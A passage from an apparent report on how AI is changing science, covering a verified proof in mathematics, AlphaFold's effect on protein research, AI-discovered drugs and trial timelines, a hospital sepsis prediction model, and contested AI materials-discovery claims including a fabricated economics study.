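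Leech and colleagues count 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release as settled by counterexamples. Some of those may also be quick to digest, although a counterexample can be very complicated. Most of the release consists of general proofs, and people have to follow the argument of a proof to learn anything beyond the fact that the theorem is true.

### Using a theorem before anyone understands it

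William Thurston, one of the great geometers of the twentieth century, thought it was not enough to know that a theorem is true. In a 1994 essay that Tao quotes, he argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they meet a quota of theorems. He had noticed that the argument over the four-colour proof was less about whether the theorem was true than about people's wish to understand why.

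Yet a checked theorem is useful immediately. For decades, mathematicians have published results of the form "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, then…". Those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions became unconditional in November, and their authors didn't have to read the Lean proof. Independent people had checked the theorem before anyone relied on it. One of the newly unconditional results is that an old, fast test for whether a number is prime never makes a mistake. The practical benefit is small, since computers already had fast tests that are almost never wrong, but many theorems in pure mathematics gain more.

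But someone who knows only the theorem's statement can't extend it. Many other conditional results assume the hypothesis for wider families of functions that Alpöge's theorem doesn't cover. To extend the proof to them, a mathematician would need to know which steps depend on special features of Dirichlet L-functions. An AI system might extend the proof without any human understanding it. Thurston's view would then depend on understanding being valuable for its own sake, since it would no longer be the only way to get more theorems.

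Mathematicians already rely on proofs they have never read, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up many thousands of pages. As with statistical software, they can ask the specialists who understand it. But perhaps only Alpöge could answer questions about the main inequality in the Riemann proof.

Tao's rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert talk on it, and he regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. This would be too strict as a rule about which results people may use, because it would have kept a correct and important theorem out of circulation for no gain in safety. It is more attractive as a way to decide who gets credit. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed in September that researchers were using Lean to put a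 date on their theorems and claim them before writing a proper explanation. Researchers who can get credit at the second of Tao's four stages have little reason to work on the other three.

Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for explaining and refereeing, and less for being first. He also warns that AI can make a proof too smooth. When he was young, he learned how the analyst Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers and writing frustrated notes in the margins. Human authors tend to show where they had trouble, with an apology or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. An AI-written paper may present hard and routine steps in the same tone. Readers can partly make up for this by asking an AI system which steps are difficult, although they then have to rely on its answer.

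Mathematicians know more theorems than they did in September, and there is no sign yet that they have lost understanding they already had, but the evidence so far shows a growing backlog of results to digest. The greater risk is to the supply of people who could explain the new results. Experts told The Straits Times that the upheaval would hit students hardest, particularly graduate students about to join the profession. Students have traditionally learned to do research by working for years on an unsolved problem. If they expect an AI system to solve it first, fewer of them may start, which would leave fewer people to read the Riemann proof.

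## Proteins and medicines: from prediction to patient

A computer can check a formal proof in a day, but finding out whether a medicine works requires giving it to people and waiting. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to patients, and each stage of checking needs its own staff, equipment and money. AI has made one early step, finding the shape of a protein, almost free.

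### Blind tests and confidence scores

Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. Each is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing how it behaves, so drug designers want to know its shape. Biologists can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that experimenters have published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s, while databases hold the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

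AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists could trust it quickly because a fair test already existed. Every two years since 1994, teams in a competition called CASP have predicted structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. Judges score each prediction out of 100 by how many amino acids are close to their true positions, and they had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. The winners' average rarely passed 40 before 2018, when the first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60. AlphaFold2 reached nearly 90 in 2020.

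In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and about 365,000 predictions for free, and a year later it had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Every prediction comes with a confidence score for each amino acid, so a biologist can rely on one part of a structure and distrust another. For proteins that AlphaFold had not trained on, predictions with higher scores tended to be more accurate.

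AlphaFold's confidence scores are sometimes wrong. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predictions with experiments and estimated that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. Terwilliger told Berkeley Lab that such errors make the affected parts unusable for detailed work like drug discovery. AlphaFold2 also leaves out the molecules that attach to a protein and change its shape, which are central to drug design.

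### A field that was ready

Structural biologists could use the predictions immediately. In x-ray crystallography, their most common method, they fire x-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape. This is much easier if they can start from the shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, that shape had to come from an earlier experiment, and Hill and Stein found that researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often when no similar protein had been solved. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points, and more than half of the starting shapes that researchers reported for such proteins came from AlphaFold.

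This way of using AlphaFold has a built-in check, because the finished structure has to agree with the x-ray data. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found slightly worse agreement in structures linked to AlphaFold. The difference disappeared once they allowed for the quality of the original data, which suggests that researchers were using AlphaFold on harder proteins. A biologist could therefore start from an unchecked prediction and learn from the experiment whether it was accurate.

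Papers citing AlphaFold2 accompanied 20.5% of the new structures that researchers deposited in 2024. Adoption was fast compared with the decades-long lags that economists have measured for most technologies. Free predictions helped, as did the equipment and training that laboratories already had. Some biologists needed help at first. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) found that AlphaFold led structural biologists to work more with computer scientists, but the effect shrank between 2022 and 2024, probably because simpler tools and better tutorials let the biologists manage alone. When DeepMind later broke up the AlphaFold team, the field had learned enough to carry on without it. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* noted that outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of the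 work.

Established scientists seem to have gained most from AlphaFold2. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, compared structural biologists with other life scientists and found that AlphaFold2 did not change how many papers the structural biologists published, but citations to their new projects rose by 10%. Highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to integrate AlphaFold2 successfully into their research. Lead authors on protein-structure papers also became more experienced on average, which may mean fewer openings for young researchers.

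*AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) linked AlphaFold2 to a 2.5% increase in papers for individual researchers, 5.1% for laboratories, and 11.5% for laboratories that used it in their methods. The larger increases for laboratories fit Cohen and Levinthal's theory that free knowledge is most useful to those who already have the expertise to use it. But stronger laboratories might have published more anyway.

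*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that AlphaFold's early effect was narrower, producing new concepts mainly among computational biologists. More widely, it revived old research questions that had stalled because nobody could solve the protein structures. This is compatible with quick uptake, since an experimenter can get a lot of use from a prediction without having new ideas about prediction.

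### More experiments, but on which proteins?

Hill and Stein found that the number of experimental protein structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's predictions became freely available in July 2021, and that leading journals kept publishing experimental structures. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that experimenters turned towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts well. The table compares the main studies.

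| Study | What it compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Proteins without a solved structure before AlphaFold, and proteins with one | 16–25% more basic research on the unsolved proteins, relative to the solved ones |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins that AlphaFold predicts confidently, and proteins it doesn't | 41% more experimental structures for fully covered proteins, but no more first structures |
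| Sun and colleagues | Structural biology after AlphaFold, and its earlier trend | Share of novel proteins 4.4 percentage points above the trend by late 2024 |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who built on AlphaFold2, and other structural biologists | 45–49% more experimental structures |

The last figure is the most likely to exaggerate AlphaFold's effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched the researchers on publication history, field and location, but they acknowledge that those who chose AlphaFold could still have been more innovative or better funded. Google DeepMind (2025), which funded the study, describes its finding of a more than 40% increase as independent.

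Hill and Stein's finding of a flat total and Mohnen and Gans's figure of 41% can both be right. If experimenters move from poorly predicted proteins to well predicted ones, the well predicted group gains relative to the other while the total stays the same.

Studies disagree about how AlphaFold affected research on novel proteins. Mohnen and Gans found that researchers mostly returned to proteins whose structures were already solved, for example to see how they change shape when a drug attaches. Sun and colleagues found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped when AlphaFold arrived. Different definitions of novelty may explain some of this disagreement, but Sun and colleagues saw the change mainly among confidently predicted proteins, where Mohnen and Gans should have seen it too. I put slightly more weight on Mohnen and Gans because they compare proteins within the same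 years, while Sun and colleagues have to assume the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line.

Future AI systems will be trained on the results of today's experiments. Mohnen and Gans warn that if experimenters neglect unfamiliar kinds of protein, those systems will have little data on such proteins.

Hill and Stein's result on basic research is stronger causal evidence because they compared proteins, rather than comparing researchers who chose to use AlphaFold with those who didn't. Research on solved and unsolved proteins grew at similar rates until 2021 and then diverged. By 2024, research on unsolved proteins had increased 35–40% relative to research on solved ones, and papers on unsolved proteins cited AlphaFold about 50% more often.

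A fertility study shows how a prediction can lead to a discovery. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that zebrafish eggs need a protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but not how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predicted structure of a little-known protein, Tmem81, led the team to suspect that it joins with two other sperm proteins to recognise Bouncer. They then ran experiments that supported the idea.

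### From a structure to a drug candidate

Drug research has not followed, at least in public data. One of the first steps in finding a drug is to test which of many small molecules attach to a protein. Hill and Stein found no significant increase in these tests on newly predicted proteins by 2024. But the estimate is imprecise, and companies keep many of their tests secret, so the study could have missed an increase.

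A shortage of promising proteins is an unlikely explanation. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. They think it more likely that researchers don't yet know enough about the biology. Before a company spends money looking for a molecule that blocks a protein, it wants evidence that blocking it would help patients. This requires experiments in cells and animals, such as switching off the protein's gene and seeing what goes wrong. A structure can suggest which experiments to run, but it doesn't replace them. Research on how proteins with newly predicted structures relate to disease has increased, so drug research may still follow.

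The evidence from patents and clinical papers is mixed. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that laboratories building on AlphaFold2 received 34.2% more patent citations than other structural biology laboratories. They also found that papers linked to AlphaFold2 were twice as likely to be cited by a clinical article, but found no such effect for researchers or laboratories. Only 100 patents cited papers that directly referenced AlphaFold2. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes the effect on applied work as moderate and mixed, and says the bottleneck is fitting AI into existing research. Jones's model of research tasks would predict something like this, since AlphaFold speeds up one task and leaves most of the others unchanged.

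### Drugs in trials

After animal tests, a company needs a regulator's permission to try a drug on people. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives the FDA's typical figures for the three phases of human trials.

| Phase | Main question | Participants | Duration | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
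| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the last column gives a success rate of about 6% or 7% for a drug that enters phase 1. If AI can design better drugs, this rate should rise.

So far, AI-discovered drugs tend to do better than others in phase 1, but the advantage may not last into later phases (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). A higher phase 1 pass rate alone has limited value. Raising it from 70% to 90% would increase approvals by 29% if the later rates held, while raising the phase 2 rate from 33% to 50% would increase them by about half. Passing phase 2 depends heavily on whether the drug acts on the right protein, which is harder for a designer to get right than a molecule's basic safety. Verge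 Genomics used AI to identify a candidate drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug failed to get beyond an early trial.

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from Takeda, was the closest to approval, and the FDA expects to decide on it in early 2027. In two phase 3 trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. But zasocitinib is a doubtful example of an AI drug. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and the protein it blocks was already a known target. Nimbus's head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug".

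Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test because AI proposed both the molecule and the protein it blocks. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and short for a disease that gets worse over years. A phase 3 trial of about 320 patients in China began in September 2026, and its main results are due around October 2029. Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an AI-optimised antibody for severe asthma, in two phase 3 trials, each with 786 planned participants. Results are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

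### If discovery took no time

Suppose AI could find the right protein and design the right molecule instantly, but trials stayed the same. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) lists older estimates for American drugs, which put the time from the first human test at about 6 years to an application for approval and 7.5 years to approval. The table combines these with a total of 12.5 years, the middle of the usual range of 10 to 15. It assumes that one of the five years before human trials is spent on animal tests.

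| Stage | Usual time (years) | Instant discovery | Instant discovery and trials half as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the protein and the molecule | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Animal tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human trials | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| FDA review | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **12.5** | **8.5** | **5.5** |

Instant discovery saves four years, or about a third of the total. It saves only 1.5 years for a drug that would have taken 10, and 6.5 for one that would have taken 15. Zasocitinib is a rough check on these numbers. If the FDA approves it on schedule, approval will come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound in 2020.

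Each drug would arrive four years sooner, but in the long run the number of approvals per year would depend on how many drugs enter trials and how many pass. At the FDA's rates, a single approval takes about 16 drugs in phase 1, 11 in phase 2 and between three and four in phase 3. If each trial enrolls 50 volunteers in phase 1, 200 in phase 2 and 1,000 in phase 3, each approved drug requires about 6,600 people. If AI supplied ten times as many candidates of the same quality, testing them all would take ten times as many volunteers, along with the doctors and clinics to look after them. AI could help more by choosing better candidates than by producing more of them, because each approval would then require fewer volunteers.

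Regulators have mostly tried to speed up their own reviews. Zasocitinib has Priority Review, which cuts the FDA's target decision time from ten months to six. In 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa to help them read and summarise documents, and announced vouchers that promise selected drugs a decision within one or two months. These measures can't save much time, because even an instant review would take only 1.5 years off the total.

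Larger time savings have come in emergencies. During the AIDS epidemic, regulators created faster routes to approval, and saquinavir, the first drug of its type, took about 6 years instead of the usual 10 to 15. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) examined how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years, and regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines in less than a year. Developers ran stages of testing at the same time, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The disease was also spreading so fast that researchers could soon count enough infections in the trials to compare the groups. For a disease that progresses slowly, such as lung scarring, researchers have to wait to see whether patients get worse.

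AI might shorten trials by finding eligible patients faster, or by predicting a drug's long-term effect from early measurements. Before relying on such predictions, researchers would need long trials to show that the early measurements predict how patients fare.

### The 17-year lag

Doctors may not use a drug even after regulators approve it. People often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice, usually citing a 2000 article by Balas and Boren. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, looked at 135 recent papers that cited this article and found that 77 repeated the number.

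Balas and Boren got 17 years by adding up averages from studies of different stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and Morris and colleagues calculate that using the whole range would put the total between 17 and 23 years. Balas and Boren also estimated, for nine areas of medicine, how long it took after a landmark study for half of the eligible patients to get a treatment. They found that use grew by 3.2 percentage points a year, and dividing 50 by 3.2 gives 15.6 years. This calculation seems to assume that use grows at a constant rate from the start, although adoption usually begins slowly and then speeds up.

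Two other studies also arrived at 17 years. *How long does biomedical research take?* points out that the three measured different, overlapping parts of the process, so their agreement is weaker support for the figure than it seems. Morris and colleagues' table lists one of the three as finding an average of 12 years from discovery to sale, with 17 at the top of its range. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on lags in medicine and found few that were comparable with one another.

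The evidence is also old. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* looked at 22 treatments that German cancer guidelines added between 2022 and 2024. On average, the recommendation came about nine years after the first human trial began. For treatments with phase 3 results, only 1.7 of those years came after the results were published. Cancer doctors may be quicker than others, and a recommendation does not guarantee that patients get the treatment. Still, most of the delay in these cases came from producing the evidence, and AI tools that read new papers for guideline writers could shorten only the time after publication.

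Shortening the lag would make research much more valuable. Morris and colleagues report that the annual return on British heart research, counting only health gains, is 6% with a lag of 25 years and 13% with a lag of 10. But some treatments have spread too soon. For 25 years, doctors gave heart attack patients the drug lidocaine to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, without any evidence that it helped.

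### A sepsis alarm that hospitals used before an outside test

A drug company must run trials before it can sell a drug, but American hospitals could switch on a prediction model that came with their record-keeping software. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large maker of such software, released a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals had good reason to want it, since each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in deaths, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, while Epic kept its details private.

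In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. At the alert level they tested, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and still raised an alarm for 18% of all patients.

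Later tests mostly agreed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results covering more than 900,000 cases and got 65%, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own studies at three sites. The outside results ranged from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a hospital couldn't know how well the model would work on its own patients without testing it. The model also used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, which was probably a weakness. By the time doctors order antibiotics, they often suspect an infection already, so an alarm then may add little.

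Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The new version scored 82% to 92% on the same measure and beat the first version at every site. In the cases it caught, the typical alarm came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, depending on the site.

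Most of its alarms were still false. At the Michigan hospital, 1,000 visits would include about 41 cases of sepsis. With the alert level set to catch 60% of cases, the model would catch about 25 of them and raise about 160 false alarms. Staff have to check each alarm, which takes time and requires them to keep the skill to judge a patient for themselves. The results also leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that appeared within the first hour, before a blood count was available. The study measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the alarms saved lives.

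American regulators responded to the spread of such software. In 2022 the FDA issued guidance that treated programs warning of sepsis as medical devices, which can require a company to show that they are safe and effective. A federal rule in December 2023 required developers of certified record-keeping software to tell hospitals how their predictive models work and how they have been tested. It did not require outside testing before hospitals used a model.

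By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, although the first outside test of it across several health systems did not appear until February 2026. Four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model.

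## New materials: results accepted before they were checked

Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before outsiders had published a test of it. Similarly, between 2023 and 2025, journals, newspapers and economists accepted three striking results in materials science before the right specialists had checked them. Two were reports of new materials, and the third was a study of how AI helps researchers look for them. Checking a new material costs much less than a drug trial. A chemist can mix powders, heat them and x-ray the product within days, but identifying the product from the x-rays takes an expert.

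### What "stable" means

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) introduced GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts new crystals. The paper reported 2.2 million new structures and listed 384,870 of them as stable, which it described as a tenfold increase in known stable materials.

"Stable" here refers to a calculated energy. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 1.0 unit per atom lower than that of the separate elements. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. The same atoms could instead form AB and leftover A, with half of the atoms in each, for an average of 0.5 units below the separate elements. A₃B counts as stable if its calculated energy is lower than that mixture's, for example 0.6 units below the separate elements, but not if it is only 0.4 units below.

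The stability calculation leaves out a lot of what a chemist needs to know. It compares a compound only with competitors that somebody has thought of, and it doesn't show how to make the compound. A material can also last without being stable in this sense. Diamond has a higher energy than graphite but lasts indefinitely, because its atoms can't easily rearrange themselves.

The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero, while chemists make most of these compounds in furnaces. Terbium and samarium, for example, are metals with very similar atoms. At absolute zero, a crystal containing both may have its lowest energy when they occupy separate, regular positions, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. In a furnace they would almost certainly mix at random, and the product would be a variation on a crystal chemists already know. Nobody is likely to make the chessboard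 version, even if a database lists it as a new compound.

### The review of GNoME's list

Two experienced materials chemists, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), found this problem throughout GNoME's list. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, appeared a little over four months after GNoME. They looked through 250 entries in a smaller showcase collection, then drew ten at random from the full list of stable structures. For all ten, they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure, usually in a more symmetrical form.

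This doesn't mean that somebody had already made all ten compounds. In one case the known crystal contained lanthanum and rubidium where GNoME had put actinium and thallium. Ten is also a small sample. If a tenth of the list, about 38,000 entries, had structures unlike anything known, a sample of ten would still miss all of them about a third of the time.

Their evidence from the full list is stronger. Crystals with artificially ordered atoms tend to have less symmetry than real ones. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which cover about a third of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among crystals known from experiments, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it covers 1% of structures. Something in the method was clearly producing arrangements that are rare in nature.

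Many other entries would be useless even if someone could make them. About 18,000 contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in tiny quantities. Another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together, these entries make up 11% of the list.

Cheetham and Seshadri had found no strikingly new compounds in GNoME's list, though they expected it to contain some. They considered the approach sound and the chemical compositions credible. But they would call a compound a material only once it had shown some useful property, and by that standard GNoME had reported no new materials. The GNoME paper's few examples of possible uses were lithium conductors for batteries, and these contained ingredients that usually break down too easily for that use.

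### A robot laboratory and its x-rays

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, tried to make predicted compounds. Its software proposes recipes by analogy with published ones. Robots mix the powders, heat them and x-ray the product, and the software changes the recipe if less than half of the product is the target compound. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted. *Nature* published the paper in the same month as the GNoME paper.

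X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms in a crystal and come out strongly only at certain angles, and a detector records them as a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. The A-Lab's software calculated the pattern each target should produce and compared it with the measured one. But a good match doesn't prove that the target is in the sample, because a known compound, or a mixture of several, may match just as well.

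Seven chemists at Princeton and University College London checked the A-Lab's results by hand and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They lacked the original measurements, so they reconstructed them from the published graphs. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues) came out as a preprint in 2024, 40 days after the A-Lab paper, and in a journal that March.

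One of the laboratory's products was supposed to contain three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, in a regular arrangement. That arrangement should produce extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had none. The pattern matched a crystal that chemists have studied for years, in which magnesium and nickel are scattered at random. For another product, the deciding peak would have been at 9.3 degrees, but the measurements started at 10. Five more products were relatives of the pigment Naples yellow, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

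The table lists the problems Leeman and colleagues found in the 36 products that the A-Lab team classed as full successes. Two of the 36 had needed human help. Some products had several problems, and only one had none.

| Problem | Products affected |
|---|---|
| The measured pattern fits the claimed compound very badly | 18 |
| The team compared the pattern with a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
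| There is no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database of known crystals | 3 |

They accepted that the laboratory had probably made three of its targets as predicted, but other chemists had already reported those three between 2021 and 2023. GNoME's developers count such cases as successful predictions because their data on known crystals ended in 2021. That is fair, but it is weaker evidence than the blind tests AlphaFold passed, because it leaves out any predicted materials that chemists tried and failed to make.

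The A-Lab team first replied that its system fell short of human standards but could quickly prove that a substance can be made. Leeman and colleagues rejected this too, because in at least 40 of 43 cases, including partial successes, the data could equally mean that the laboratory had not made the predicted compound.

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, almost 26 months after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) explain that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake, then re-examined the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. Referees reviewed this analysis. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

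The correction settles the dispute over novelty in the critics' favour. The two sides still disagree about how many targets the laboratory made, partly because they define success differently. The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while the critics wanted proof that the atoms were arranged exactly as predicted. By the team's definition, the robots made 36 of 57 compounds that were new to their recipe software. This is an achievement in automation, even if other chemists had already made the compounds.

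The laboratory definitely failed to make 17 of its targets, 16 of which calculations had classed as stable. Slow reactions were the most common obstacle, affecting 11 of the 17. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between a target's calculated stability and whether the robots could make it, but all the targets were stable or very nearly so, which would make a link hard to see.

The original claim of 41 novel compounds persisted after the critique. *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, a review article from January 2026, repeats the figure, and so does a summary line in the corrected paper. *Nature*'s referees had approved the paper, so the claim was not, strictly speaking, accepted unchecked, but their review missed the main problem and the correction was slow.

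### A study that pleased everyone

The third result was a study about AI, written by a person as far as anyone knows. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, reported on an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists. With the tool, they supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more prototypes. He also reported that the best scientists gained the most and that many scientists enjoyed their work less.

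In *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (*Wall Street Journal*, November 2025), Dugan and Lahart trace how the paper spread. Toner-Rodgers first presented it at a lunchtime seminar in June 2024. That November he presented it at the National Bureau of Economic Research, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. *Nature* covered it, and in December the *Journal* ran an article with a photograph of him between two leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who both praised the work. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it.

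Autor had hoped that AI would narrow the gap between experts and other workers, but the paper found that AI widened it. It also found a large increase in productivity, which Acemoglu had doubted AI would produce. The paper was still welcome because it offered detailed data on a widely asked question that few people could answer.

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, found the paper hard to believe because the technology seemed too good for when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. On 5 January 2025, he wrote to Acemoglu and Autor. Five days later, one of MIT's schools was still promoting the research in Daniel (2025), *Will AI help or hurt workers?*, presumably without knowing about the email.

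At the end of January, Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com. The organization found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. Whoever controlled it could have sent emails that seemed to come from Corning. The two professors took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. On 16 May, a little over four months after Elkan's email, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the findings, and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn.

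Dugan and Lahart report that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. He told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only an agreement to use them, after the company wanted to pull out. Corning and 3M both say they never ran the experiment and gave him no data.

A materials scientist would have had good reasons to be suspicious of the study. Shindel (2025), in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, points out that few companies study such a wide range of materials, and that even large companies assign only a small fraction of their researchers to discovering new materials. The study also used a single score to measure how new each material was, although alloys and plastics differ from their predecessors in quite different ways. Shindel wrote this after MIT's announcement, when the flaws were easier to see. But when the study first appeared, Robert Palgrave,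 one of the chemists who had criticised the A-Lab, questioned how it defined novelty.

The economists who made the paper famous knew statistics well, and its statistics looked excellent, but they knew too little about such laboratories to notice that this one was implausible. Peer review might not have helped, since a leading economics journal had already invited a revised version, according to Toner-Rodgers's website. Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed invented data either. Earlier drafts contained some clues, such as the number of research teams, which fell from 421 to 221 between April and September 2024. The most decisive check would have been to ask the company, using contact details that didn't come from the author.

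Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of people using a result before it was checked, because they cited the paper in policy discussions before any journal had accepted it. Citing a study in testimony, though, is a much weaker use of it than basing a decision on it.

### Materials discovery in 2026

The mistake about disorder happened again with MatterGen, an AI system that designs materials with requested properties. Microsoft presented it in January 2025 and described making one of the materials it proposed, a very hard oxide of tantalum and chromium. Fifteen months later, Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, showed that the product was essentially a compound that chemists had first reported in 1971. The 1971 compound was in MatterGen's training data, but the software didn't detect the match. The known compound is slightly harder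 to compress than Microsoft's sample, at 181 gigapascals compared with 169.

No one had reported the exact proportions that MatterGen proposed, and chemists disagree about when a new mixture of known ingredients counts as a new material. Juelsholt's result shows that a novelty check by software can fail even when the answer is in its own data. Juelsholt examined only this compound, so the result doesn't show how many of MatterGen's other proposals are new.

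Automated laboratories have become more versatile. Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle (2025), in *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis*, describe one called MINERVA, which makes, purifies and analyses seven materials of five very different kinds. Purification is useful because the A-Lab's samples were often mixtures, which are hard to identify. Anker, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Synthesis of Nanoparticles with Target Scattering Patterns*, had a laboratory try to make nanoparticles with a chosen x-ray scattering pattern. Such a laboratory can measure directly whether it has reached its goal, and its researchers don't have to claim a discovery. Juelsholt, a co-author, has criticised AI discovery claims and is also helping to build better laboratories.

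Standards for proving that a compound is new existed long before the A-Lab, and major chemical societies already required evidence of a compound's composition as well as its structure. Leeman and colleagues argued that, to meet such standards, an automated laboratory should rule out every known compound that could plausibly have formed and compare ordered and disordered versions of the target. They also objected to counting a sample that is only half pure as a success.

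Other researchers want to improve the data that AI systems learn from. Solvay Institutes (2025) published a case for training on experimental rather than calculated results. AlphaGalileo's *From “dark data” to smart labs* reports on a March 2026 plan to combine the two. One problem, according to the plan, is that calculated databases often describe perfect crystals at absolute zero. Better data could reduce false predictions before anyone tries to make the materials.

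*From prediction to realization*, a 2026 review, reports that laboratories had so far made only several hundred of the millions of structures predicted to be stable. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so these figures don't give a success rate.

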